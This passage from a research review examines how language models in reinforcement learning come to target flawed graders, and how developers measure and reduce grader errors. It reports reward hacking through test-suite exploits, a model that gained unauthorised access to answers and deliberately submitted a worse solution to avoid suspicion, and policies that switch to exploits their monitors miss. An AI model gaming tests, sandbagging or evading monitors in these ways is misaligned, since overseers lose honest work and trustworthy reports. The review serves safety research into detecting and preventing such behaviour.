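- The *learning speed* of each skill is how fast practice improves it. (The post calls this "learnability", but it is a different property from the learnability of a grader's errors.)
- *Transfer* is how much training on one kind of task changes habits and skills on others.

On a single kind of task, reasoning about the grader can beat the direct skill in two ways. It may start with a higher success rate and spread before the direct skill catches up, or it may start level or behind but improve quickly enough to soon overtake it.

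Training on more kinds of task changes the result because learning transfers between tasks. If all the tasks have the same starting skills and affect each other in the same way, the equations are the same as for a single task, but with faster effective learning. When skill at satisfying graders transfers very well, enough variety eventually makes that skill prevail, even from a poor start. When it transfers only about as well as the tendency to think about graders, variety helps it if there is already a positive skill gap or if the skill improves very quickly.

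A stripped-down version gives a sense of scale. Suppose the policy reasons about its grader in 1 response out of 1,000 and succeeds in half of those, while direct attempts succeed 20% of the time. With the softmax slowdown for rare behaviours,

rate of change of the habit's log-odds = N × g(1 − g) × (y − x),

where g is the share of responses that reason about the grader, y and x are the success rates with and without such reasoning, and N is the number of kinds of task. This assumes that the habit transfers fully between tasks. Suppose also that direct skills don't transfer at all, that they learn by the same rule, and that y stays at 50%.

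With one kind of task, direct attempts reach a 50% success rate before the habit has noticeably grown, after which training works against it. For the habit to reach half of all responses before direct attempts reach 50% success, it needs about 900 kinds of task, or about 8,900 if it starts at 1 in 10,000. Both figures would be lower if practice also improved y. *Physics of RL* also finds that a habit that is rarer at the start needs a greater variety of tasks to dominate, and that this relationship is nearly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales.

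The post also simulates varied tasks, where transfer between tasks depends on how similar they are. Variety still favours reasoning about the grader, as long as that reasoning gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as direct skills.

The argument depends mostly on those two conditions, which nobody has measured in a large training run. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic. For example, it assumes that getting better at the task doesn't help a policy that reasons about its grader, although that policy has to write the same kind of program as one that just does the task. It proposes experiments with small language models in which researchers would set the skill gap, measure the transfer and test whether the equations hold.

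One reader of the post raised two good objections. The first was that the model should account for the extra reasoning needed to target the grader, since a policy that must solve most of each task anyway may gain little from it. The second was that arithmetic also transfers widely and has nothing to do with seeking reward. I think the second objection matters more than the post suggests. Careful checking and close reading of instructions help on almost every task, so a general habit of targeting the grader has to compete with general honest skills as well as narrow ones.

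Grader errors enter this model through the skill gap. A flaw that a policy can infer raises y without changing x, and many different flaws can keep the average gap positive. But a gap can also exist without any errors. Suppose the median task doesn't mention empty lists, but the designer intends the function to raise an error for them, and the tests correctly check for this. A policy that considers what a tester would try will pass more often than one that follows the text alone. Every grade is right, but training still rewards thinking about the tests. Such thinking serves the task, so the policy isn't yet targeting its grader in the full sense, but it is practising the skill it would need to do so.

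### Traits that spread without earning reward

The Price equation makes it possible to state a more general challenge to the word "only". The short version given earlier has one term, but Soubki and colleagues derive two:

change in the trait's average level = covariance(ω, s) + average of (ω × Δs).

As before, s is how strongly a response shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which an update multiplies that response's probability. Δs is the change in the response's own trait score during the update.

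1. After the update, the average trait level is the old average of ω × (s + Δs), since ω converts old probabilities into new ones.
2. Subtracting the old level leaves the average of ωs, minus the average of s, plus the average of ωΔs.
3. Probabilities must still add up to 1, so the average of ω is 1. The first two parts are therefore the covariance of ω and s.

The covariance is the *selection* term, which covers changes in how often each response appears. The rest is the *transmission* term, which covers changes in how strongly the same response shows the trait.

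Suppose the policy writes eight programs and a faultless grader accepts the four correct ones. Three of the correct programs came with a remark about hidden tests, perhaps because longer reasoning produces both more remarks and better programs. One of the wrong programs came with such a remark too. If the update multiplies the probability of each correct response by 1.1 and of each wrong one by 0.9, the covariance is

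(3 × 1.1 + 1 × 0.9) ÷ 8 − 0.5 = 0.025.

The share of responses that include remarks about tests rises from 50% to 52.5% in one update, although the remarks did not contribute to the reward. Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking*.

They demonstrated it in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. The chance of reward depended only on a hidden quality score. They then gave some responses a trait that had no effect on reward. The trait spread when it was more common among high-quality responses and declined when it was less common among them, even though the reward function was the same.

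The experiment with suggested answers, in which a small model came to follow nearly every wrong suggestion, is a less pure case. Soubki and colleagues also ran it with suggestions that were right only 10% or 25% of the time, and with no suggestions. They tested the model on 512 questions, each with two different wrong suggestions. After training in any of these three conditions, changing the suggestion had almost no effect on the model's answers.

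At 25%, following a suggestion earns no more reward than a blind guess. The habit therefore spread only where it earned more than guessing, so the simulation is better evidence that a habit can spread by correlation alone.

Soubki and colleagues also tested the equation on 15 features of the internal activity of Qwen3.5-2B-Base while it trained on school mathematics. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally became stronger, and those associated with wrong answers generally became weaker. The equation's estimates of these changes had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes. However, the features stopped changing after about 3 to 5 updates, while accuracy continued to improve. A feature's correlation with reward can be brief, and the hitchhiking stops when that correlation ends.

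However, the habit may remain after the correlation has gone. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that goals from early training can persist through later training.

The transmission term deserves more attention than it has received when the trait is grader-targeting. Whether a program contains a table of answers depends only on its text, so Δs is zero for that trait. But an update could leave the policy just as likely to write a correct median function while making it rely more on predictions about the tests when it writes one. Grader-targeting would then increase with no change in visible behaviour, and a covariance calculated from the text of responses would miss the increase. Soubki and colleagues removed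 this term from their internal experiment by freezing the layers they measured, which they say may be impractical in real training.

The equation therefore shows that the strict claim can fail, because reasoning about graders can spread even under a perfect grader if it tends to accompany correct work. Neither experiment tracked such reasoning, so they don't show whether this happens in practice or whether the effect would be large enough to matter. The equation accounts for changes that have already occurred, but forecasting the next hundred updates would require knowing how the covariance will change.

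Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for separating the training pressures behind such changes. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood designed it to replace qualitative arguments about why a trait spreads with quantities that researchers can measure and compare, and they report testing it across several training set-ups. The framework predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward, even when total compute stays the same.

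That is a stricter prediction than *Physics of RL*'s, where adding tasks also adds training. With a fixed training budget, each new kind of task leaves the model less practice at the skills specific to the other kinds, while it can practise a general strategy on all of them. If the prediction holds, a developer could make grader-targeting more likely by adding varied tasks, even if no grader got worse. But the prediction applies to any strategy that transfers between tasks, so variety should also favour careful reading and checking.

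### Do later checkpoints side with the grader?

Researchers can tell a grader-targeting policy from an honest one only when the policy believes that the grader rewards something different from what the designer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to create such cases, and the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies it to OpenAI models.

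The researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. Both copies then do the same task, and the difference in their behaviour shows whose preference the model follows. A model that ignores its grader should not shift toward the grader's supposed preference. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve an odd claim there or recognise it as a test.

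They applied this to checkpoints (saved copies) from different stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor to be honest and then finds that it can finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
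|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference between the two rates matters more than either rate alone. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate substantially, probably because they made the model think more about honesty in general.

A second test used harmless preferences in coding style, such as double quotation marks or a particular way of writing loops. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. When the documents gave conflicting preferences to two authorities other than the grader, the effect stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This is the study's most useful control, because if later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing what they read, the effect should have risen for every pairing.

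The strength of the trend varied between evaluations. All the o3 checkpoints came from one run, so the results can't show how much another run would differ. Since the researchers left out safety training, the figures don't describe a released product.

Højmark and colleagues also looked at versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that others had trained to cheat on tests. These versions shifted an average of 86 percentage points toward the grader's supposed preference, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

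None of this isolates grader error as the cause. The o3 results compare less training with more, under whatever graders OpenAI used. Separating out the effect of errors would require repeating the run with the same tasks and better graders. The gpt-oss comparison is closer, because the extra training rewarded cheating, but the unmodified model had no extra training. A third version, trained for as long on the same tasks with tests that can't be cheated, would show how much of the rise from 33 to 86 points came from the flaws. The o3 trend fits Cotra's argument about errors, but it fits equally well the study's own proposal that training on outcomes teaches models to track graders whether or not the graders make mistakes.

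In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the finding on Olmo 3, whose developers have released checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways besides its graders. The result still counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning on checkable answers will produce a measurable rise. It may also be relevant that Olmo 3 showed few exploits after training. OLMo-3 32B never took the shortcut in the train puzzles of Helff and colleagues.

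There is also less systematic evidence that models think about graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in their reasoning in 30% to 32% of transcripts from tests designed to reveal this. It also cites an Anthropic report of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Such transcripts are clearer evidence that a model is reasoning about its evaluators than any difference in averages. But a model can act on a belief without writing it down, and its written reasoning often doesn't match what it then does.

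This kind of targeting may be hard to train away. Suppose a developer catches a grader-targeting policy lying and starts penalising lies. The policy could become honest, or it could learn that graders in this setting now penalise lies, and both responses earn the same reward. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* lists as its first problem whether reward-seeking models are harder to align in practice.

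### Predicting the grader before exploiting it

A policy can't deliberately exploit a grader's errors unless it can predict them. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tracked when that ability develops. They trained seven open models on competition programming problems with a flawed test suite, and studied Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct most closely. A program that didn't solve the problem could still pass by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, ending the test run early, or adding a file that changes how the tests run. The prompt didn't mention the tests or these weaknesses.

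Beigi and colleagues measured three abilities: judging whether a program is correct, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and identifying a way to pass without solving the problem. They looked for signs of each in the model's written reasoning and for corresponding patterns in its internal activity. They also asked the model direct questions about a fixed set of programs, without telling it how those programs had scored. Two AI judges scored the written reasoning and the answers, and people checked a sample of the scores.

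The pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 86%. On a complete set of tests, it peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. Most of the exploitation came in the last sixty steps, when it rose to about 65% of responses. All three abilities had increased before then, first judging correctness, then predicting the tests, and then finding exploits. When a checkpoint scored high on the direct questions but still rarely cheated, heavy cheating tended to follow later.

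One example from the study, a list-sorting task, shows a different order. At step 20 the model sorted the list honestly. At step 40 it returned the object that equals anything, apparently thinking this was a correct solution. At step 80 it was unsure. By step 140 it wrote that this did not solve the problem but would pass the tests, and submitted it anyway. The model learned the trick before it understood why it worked. So a policy may begin with the kind of reinforced habit that Turner describes and end up reasoning about its grader, without any change in the program it submits.

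The researchers then changed the grader during training. When they blocked some exploits, the models moved to those that still worked. When they switched to the complete tests, cheating fell, but the models could still identify the exploits when asked, and cheating quickly returned when the researchers restored the flawed tests. Suppressing the internal patterns for all three abilities also reduced cheating, with little effect on ordinary coding accuracy. This suggests that the models used these abilities when they cheated and had not merely acquired them alongside the cheating.

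These experiments come closer than the o3 study to isolating grader error, because the researchers varied the grader. They also ran training with a hardened version of the tests and with random rewards. The switches show that rewarded errors decide whether a model *uses* its knowledge of the tests. The source of that knowledge is harder to establish. Judging whether a program is correct and predicting whether it will pass are useful under a faultless grader too, because such a grader passes exactly the correct programs. Only the third ability, finding a way to pass without solving the problem, depends on the tests having a flaw.

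A model can also predict a grader without targeting it. Beigi and colleagues note that a model can use the same ability to write programs that both pass the tests and solve the problem. The three exploits came from one test suite and worked on every problem, so a model could do very well by learning three tricks. Its move to a new exploit when an old one stopped working suggests that it learned something broader than a single trick, but the experiment is still very different from one with hundreds of graders that each have a different flaw.

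## Measuring and reducing each property

To stop a policy from exploiting its grader, a developer first needs to know what kinds of errors the grader makes. All the measurements below require a source of truth from outside the training run, such as a much longer test suite or an expert, because the training record alone isn't enough to identify which accepted responses are wrong.

### Measuring rate and size

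To measure the error rate, an auditor labels a sample of the policy's own responses early in training and again late. Sampling accepted and rejected responses separately is efficient, but the auditor must then convert the results into false-positive and false-negative rates. Suppose the grader has accepted 6,000 of 10,000 responses. The auditor checks 200 accepted responses and finds 10 wrong, then checks 200 rejected ones and finds 20 right. Scaled to all 10,000 responses, that is about 300 false positives among 3,900 bad responses and 400 false negatives among 6,100 good ones. The false-positive rate is therefore 7.7% and the false-negative rate 6.6%, even though errors were twice as common among the rejected responses.

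Estimates from small samples can be far off. Zhu and Kang first checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answer keys from *Spurious Rewards* and found that 8 (40%) were right, but their full recheck put the share at 16.4%. They also note that finding no errors in 100 checks shows only, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is below about 3%. An auditor would need about 30,000 checks with no errors to rule out an error that affects one response in 10,000.

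El Mansouri and colleagues give a formula for the number of labels needed to estimate J. With 747 correct and 747 incorrect answers, it guarantees an estimate within 0.108 of the true value 95% of the time, which is a relative error of 18% to 24% for their two mathematics reward models. This guarantee is conservative, and an ordinary confidence interval would be less than half as wide. But the number of labels needed for a given relative error grows as 1/J², so the worst graders need the most labels.

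To measure error size, the auditor compares each reward with the true reward and records the largest gaps as well as the average. A random sample can miss a rare but very large error, so it helps to label some of the highest-scoring responses, where large undeserved rewards are concentrated. With a pass/fail grader, it is more useful to record how many other responses in the group passed.

This measurement needs a true reward on the same scale as the grader's, and many reward models don't have one. It also misses large errors on text that the policy hasn't written yet. A search for high-scoring nonsense can find some of these errors.

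### Measuring pattern

Grading the same response several times separates errors that vary from errors that persist, which a single round of grading can't do. Suppose two judges each accept 20% of wrong responses, and each grades every response five times. The first errs at random, independently each time, so it accepts only about 0.03% of wrong responses all five times. The second always accepts the same wrong responses, so it accepts 20% of them all five times.

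Test suites don't need this check because they usually give the same program the same result every time, which is why *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes their false positives as persistent. But a policy can't necessarily learn a persistent error, as the grader that accepted programs by length showed. The next step is to look for features that the misgraded responses share, such as length, format, subject or wording.

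Grader errors sometimes follow an obvious pattern. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of one mathematics checker's failures on answers it was meant to accept. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the answer key was 10,000 or more.

A stronger test changes a feature of the response without changing its substance. One study in the survey trained a policy against a model that scored individual reasoning steps, then rephrased the policy's responses. Rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward, which means that much of the gain had come from the wording.

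An auditor can only test features that somebody has thought of and that the policy already produces. Testing many features also creates false alarms. If an auditor tests 1,000 irrelevant features at the usual 5% significance threshold, about 50 will appear to matter. A feature may also seem to cause grader errors only because it is common on hard problems, where the grader makes more mistakes.

### Measuring learnability

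The direct test of whether a policy will learn to exploit grader errors is to train one briefly, with several random seeds, and score its responses at each checkpoint with a trusted grader. If the training reward keeps rising while the trusted score stalls or falls, the policy has probably learned to exploit an error. Sorting the responses into exploits and honest attempts gives the acceptance rate of each, from which the exploitable margin can be calculated.

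A developer can make a model more likely to find an exploit during reinforcement learning by first training it on examples of that exploit. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, which then cheated in 4.7% of responses before reinforcement learning began. Such a test shows whether reinforcement learning would amplify an exploit, but not whether the policy would have found it unaided.

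A short run can easily end before exploitation becomes visible, which took about 250, 450 and 478 steps in the experiments described earlier. A larger model might also find grader errors that a small one missed. Sampling programs before training, as in Zhang's audit of weak tests, takes less compute but covers only mistakes that the model already makes.

The trusted grader can fail too. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained policies against judges that reason before giving a verdict. The policies learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge used as the reference. It helps if the trusted grader works differently from the training grader, for example by running a program that the training grader only reads.

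### Matching remedies to errors

| Property | Remedies | What they leave |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of random errors | Independent second opinions, corrections for known rates, longer training | Errors that the graders share |
| Size | Caps on reward, dropping the division by the standard deviation | Frequent small errors that follow a pattern |
| Pattern | Repairing the test, answer key or rule at fault | Faults that nobody has found |
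| Learnability | Removing examples of cheating from earlier training, hardening judges, confining what the policy learns from exploits | Exploits unlike those the developer knew about |

Fixing the source of an error often takes little money or compute. Gupta and Joshi report that hardening the graders for a set of tool-using tasks cut exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without reducing honest success. An automated repair process fixed 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. To reduce false negatives, one system runs a small AI verifier only on answers that the rule-based checker rejects. This added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and made each training step 6% slower. The system's developers did not report how often the AI verifier accepts wrong answers.

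Published advice conflicts on which errors to reduce first. Plesner and colleagues recommend high *precision*, the share of accepted responses that are right, while Rad and colleagues recommend a high J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. Under the formula for GRPO's signal, the better choice seems to depend on how often the policy succeeds. Suppose a strict grader accepts 1% of wrong answers and rejects 50% of right ones, while a lenient one accepts 20% and rejects 5%. The lenient grader has the higher J (0.75 against 0.49). But if the policy succeeds 10% of the time, the strict grader keeps 62% of the error-free signal and the lenient one only 50%. If the policy succeeds half the time, the strict grader keeps 56% and the lenient one 76%. This comparison holds only for random errors. If the policy could learn which wrong answers the lenient grader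 accepts, the strict grader would be safer at either success rate.

### Votes and shared mistakes

If three judges each misgrade 10% of responses independently, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them err:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

If all three judges make their mistakes on the same responses, the majority's error rate stays at 10%. If half of each judge's errors are shared by all the judges and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time, and adding more judges of the same kind cannot bring that below 5%.

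An error survives a vote when most of the panel makes the same error at once. A policy in training gains the most reward from finding these errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much AI judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether the first implies the second. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the right answer for each of 1,000 items. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives

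effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The judges' errors were so correlated that even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. The panel of nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% predicted for independent judges. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

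Two-thirds of the items were ones on which people disagreed moderately or strongly, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most people didn't choose. But Kohli found about the same number of effective votes on a test of judging which of two AI responses is better. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that stronger judges are more accurate but share more of their remaining errors. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as Google's Gemini models had with each other (0.40). Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83, which suggests choosing judges that differ from each other. But a more independent panel didn't always give the most accurate majority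 vote. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) explains that the formula for effective votes describes how errors average out, so it doesn't directly predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

None of these measurements involved training. The closest evidence comes from policies graded against the majority of their own answers, so the voters are nearly identical. Gupta and Joshi cite one such run in which the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the rewards kept rising.

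### Correcting for known error rates

Random errors that remain after a vote still have a predictable average effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this to derive two corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*.

The *backward correction* changes the rewards so that their averages match the true ones. It needs both the false-positive rate a and the false-negative rate b. El Mansouri and colleagues, who use the same idea, give the formula

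corrected reward = (reward − a) ÷ (1 − a − b).

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, an accepted response gets a reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. A good response, which the grader accepts 90% of the time, averages 1, and a bad one, which it accepts 20% of the time, averages 0.

The correction doesn't identify which responses were misgraded. If the same two rates apply to every task, subtracting the group's average leaves the ordinary advantage divided by J. This scales the random variation by the same factor as the signal, so the benefit probably comes from larger updates within a fixed budget and from restoring the strength of the reward relative to a drift penalty. When J is small, the updates become very noisy.

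GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the correction, so El Mansouri and colleagues divide instead by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without errors. On school mathematics, this raised accuracy from 76.5% to 79.1% with one reward model and from 72.4% to 75.2% with another. They also tried correcting the rewards without changing the division. According to their algebra, this should have no effect, but accuracy with the first reward model fell to 72.8%, so chance differences between runs may be as large as the gains. Without the division, the correction raised accuracy in all four combinations of model and reward model, by 2.3 to 6.7 points.

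The *forward correction* weights the updates so that their average direction is right, and needs only the false-negative rate, b. One simple choice is to weight accepted responses by b and rejected ones by b − 1, which are 0.1 and −0.9 in the example. The average weight is then 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 for good responses and 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7 for bad ones. Training therefore pushes down only the bad responses, and the false-positive rate affects the strength of this push but not its direction.

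Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small AI verifier recheck some answers a rule-based checker rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of the rejections is enough. When the planted false negatives depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

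Neither correction suits an exploitable error, because both rely on average rates. Suppose the false-positive rate a is 0.05, the false-negative rate b is 0.1, and the grader accepts a certain exploit every time. Before the backward correction, a correct response receives an average reward of 0.9 and the exploit receives 1. After it, they receive 1 and 1.12, so the correction slightly widens the gap. As the exploit spreads, the false-positive rate also rises, and the old estimate no longer applies. Measuring it again wouldn't help for long, because J = 1 − a − b eventually falls to zero or below and the formula stops working.

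Wrong answer keys cause trouble for the same reason. Zhu and Kang trained on data in which half the keys were wrong in ways that matched the model's own mistakes. The forward correction and four other algorithms did no better than plain GRPO, and all ended more than 3 points below training on correct keys. Gupta and Joshi point out that the forward correction failed even when it had the true error rates.

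### Hardening the judge

If a policy can learn to fool an AI judge, a developer can train the judge on the responses that fool it. *AdvJudge-Zero* is the best test of this during reinforcement learning. It searched for short pieces of text that flipped the judge's verdict and trained the judge to reject them, which ended the collapses. Gupta and Joshi report that the average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42 over ten seeds. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, which suggests that much of the drop in the average came from preventing a few disastrous runs.

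A new search against the hardened judges still found text that they wrongly accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Hardening had removed the exploits that the policy was likely to find in those runs, but a different policy or a longer run might find others. Another group trained a judge on truncated responses labelled as wrong, which cut its false-positive rate on a set of known tricks to 0.1%. They didn't test whether a policy in training could find new tricks.

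Searches like these can also exaggerate the danger. The original search pushed false-positive rates above 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. With text that a model might realistically write, the rates were 27.5% to 58% for judges based on Llama models and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma.

### Confining exploits to removable parameters

Another approach is to let the policy exploit the grader during training, then remove the exploits it learned. Developers often use a *monitor*, a program or AI model that flags suspicious responses, and subtract reward from whatever it flags. But the policy can then learn the exploits that the monitor misses. Ward and colleagues propose GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), in which the monitor's flags determine which parameters each update changes but don't affect the reward.

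GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two sets of new parameters, one to keep and one to discard. Both are active while the policy writes its responses. Unflagged responses update both sets, while flagged ones update only the set to discard, at double strength. GRAFT also leaves flagged responses out of the group's average. In the earlier group of eight median programs, flagging the answer table would lower that average from 0.5 to 0.43 and raise each correct program's advantage from +1.00 to +1.14. During training, extra *anchor* updates with only the set to keep active ensure that it still works on its own. The developer deletes the other set after training.

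Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on the number puzzles from *Countdown-Code*, with a monitor that detected one of three kinds of cheating. When they penalised flagged responses, Qwen3-8B stopped cheating in that way but switched to a kind the monitor couldn't detect, which appeared in about 26% of responses. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the model was honest. With GRAFT, the full model cheated in up to 38% of responses, but deleting the second set cut cheating of all kinds to nearly zero. The remaining model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training, measured on a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible. When both sets learned from every response, deleting one of them still left a cheating rate of about 22%, so the drop to nearly zero depended on directing the updates.

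The undetected exploits never became common in that experiment, probably because the detected one already earned full reward and they could not add to it. This can't explain every result, since in some smaller experiments the full model used undetected exploits throughout training and GRAFT still reduced their use.

Ward and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate recorded solutions to programming tasks. Half the solutions involved cheating, and the researchers labelled a fifth of those. When a prompt told the trained model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did, whereas the untrained model cheated on roughly 30% of them. Without that prompt, most methods produced little cheating and the comparison was unclear. The researchers ran each method only once, and the experiment did not use reinforcement learning.

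GRAFT can fail in several ways. If the full policy ends up always cheating, it produces no honest work to learn from. Useful skills can end up in the parameters that the developer deletes, and GRAFT often left models worse at the task than a penalty did. The deleted parameters learn from detected exploits, and what they learn may not extend to undetected ones. In two of six small test environments, performance fell almost to zero without the anchor updates. Ward and colleagues chose environments in which penalties backfire and used simple rule-based monitors in their reinforcement learning experiments, so they don't know how often GRAFT would beat a penalty in practice.

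### How well the remedies have held up

Researchers have tested most remedies against only one kind of error. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies and found only seven that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. No remedy has worked against random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Alternating with a perfect grader prevented collapse in the decimal-sum experiment, but even then the policy still produced the trigger.

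A proposed reporting protocol would make such results easier to compare. Researchers would name the exact grader and its settings, and give its false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. They would say whether the errors are random or follow a pattern, and deliberately try to fool any AI judge. They would also plot a trusted score beside the training reward, repeat runs with different seeds and use more than one family of models. To check for gains like those in *Spurious Rewards*, they would compare results with random rewards and use test problems published after the model's training data ends.

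The protocol has no entry for error size, probably because the survey mostly concerns pass/fail rewards. It also omits the rates at which the grader accepts honest attempts and exploits. Reporting both rates separately for easy and hard tasks would let readers calculate the exploitable margin.

The evidence behind the protocol is narrow. Nearly all the training studies used Qwen models, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The policies rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from one run or one pairing of policy and judge. Because the studies differ so much, Gupta and Joshi compare the direction of the effects but not their size. Companies increasingly train models on long tasks that require tools, but for these tasks Gupta and Joshi found only audits of the graders and no studies of how grader errors affect training.
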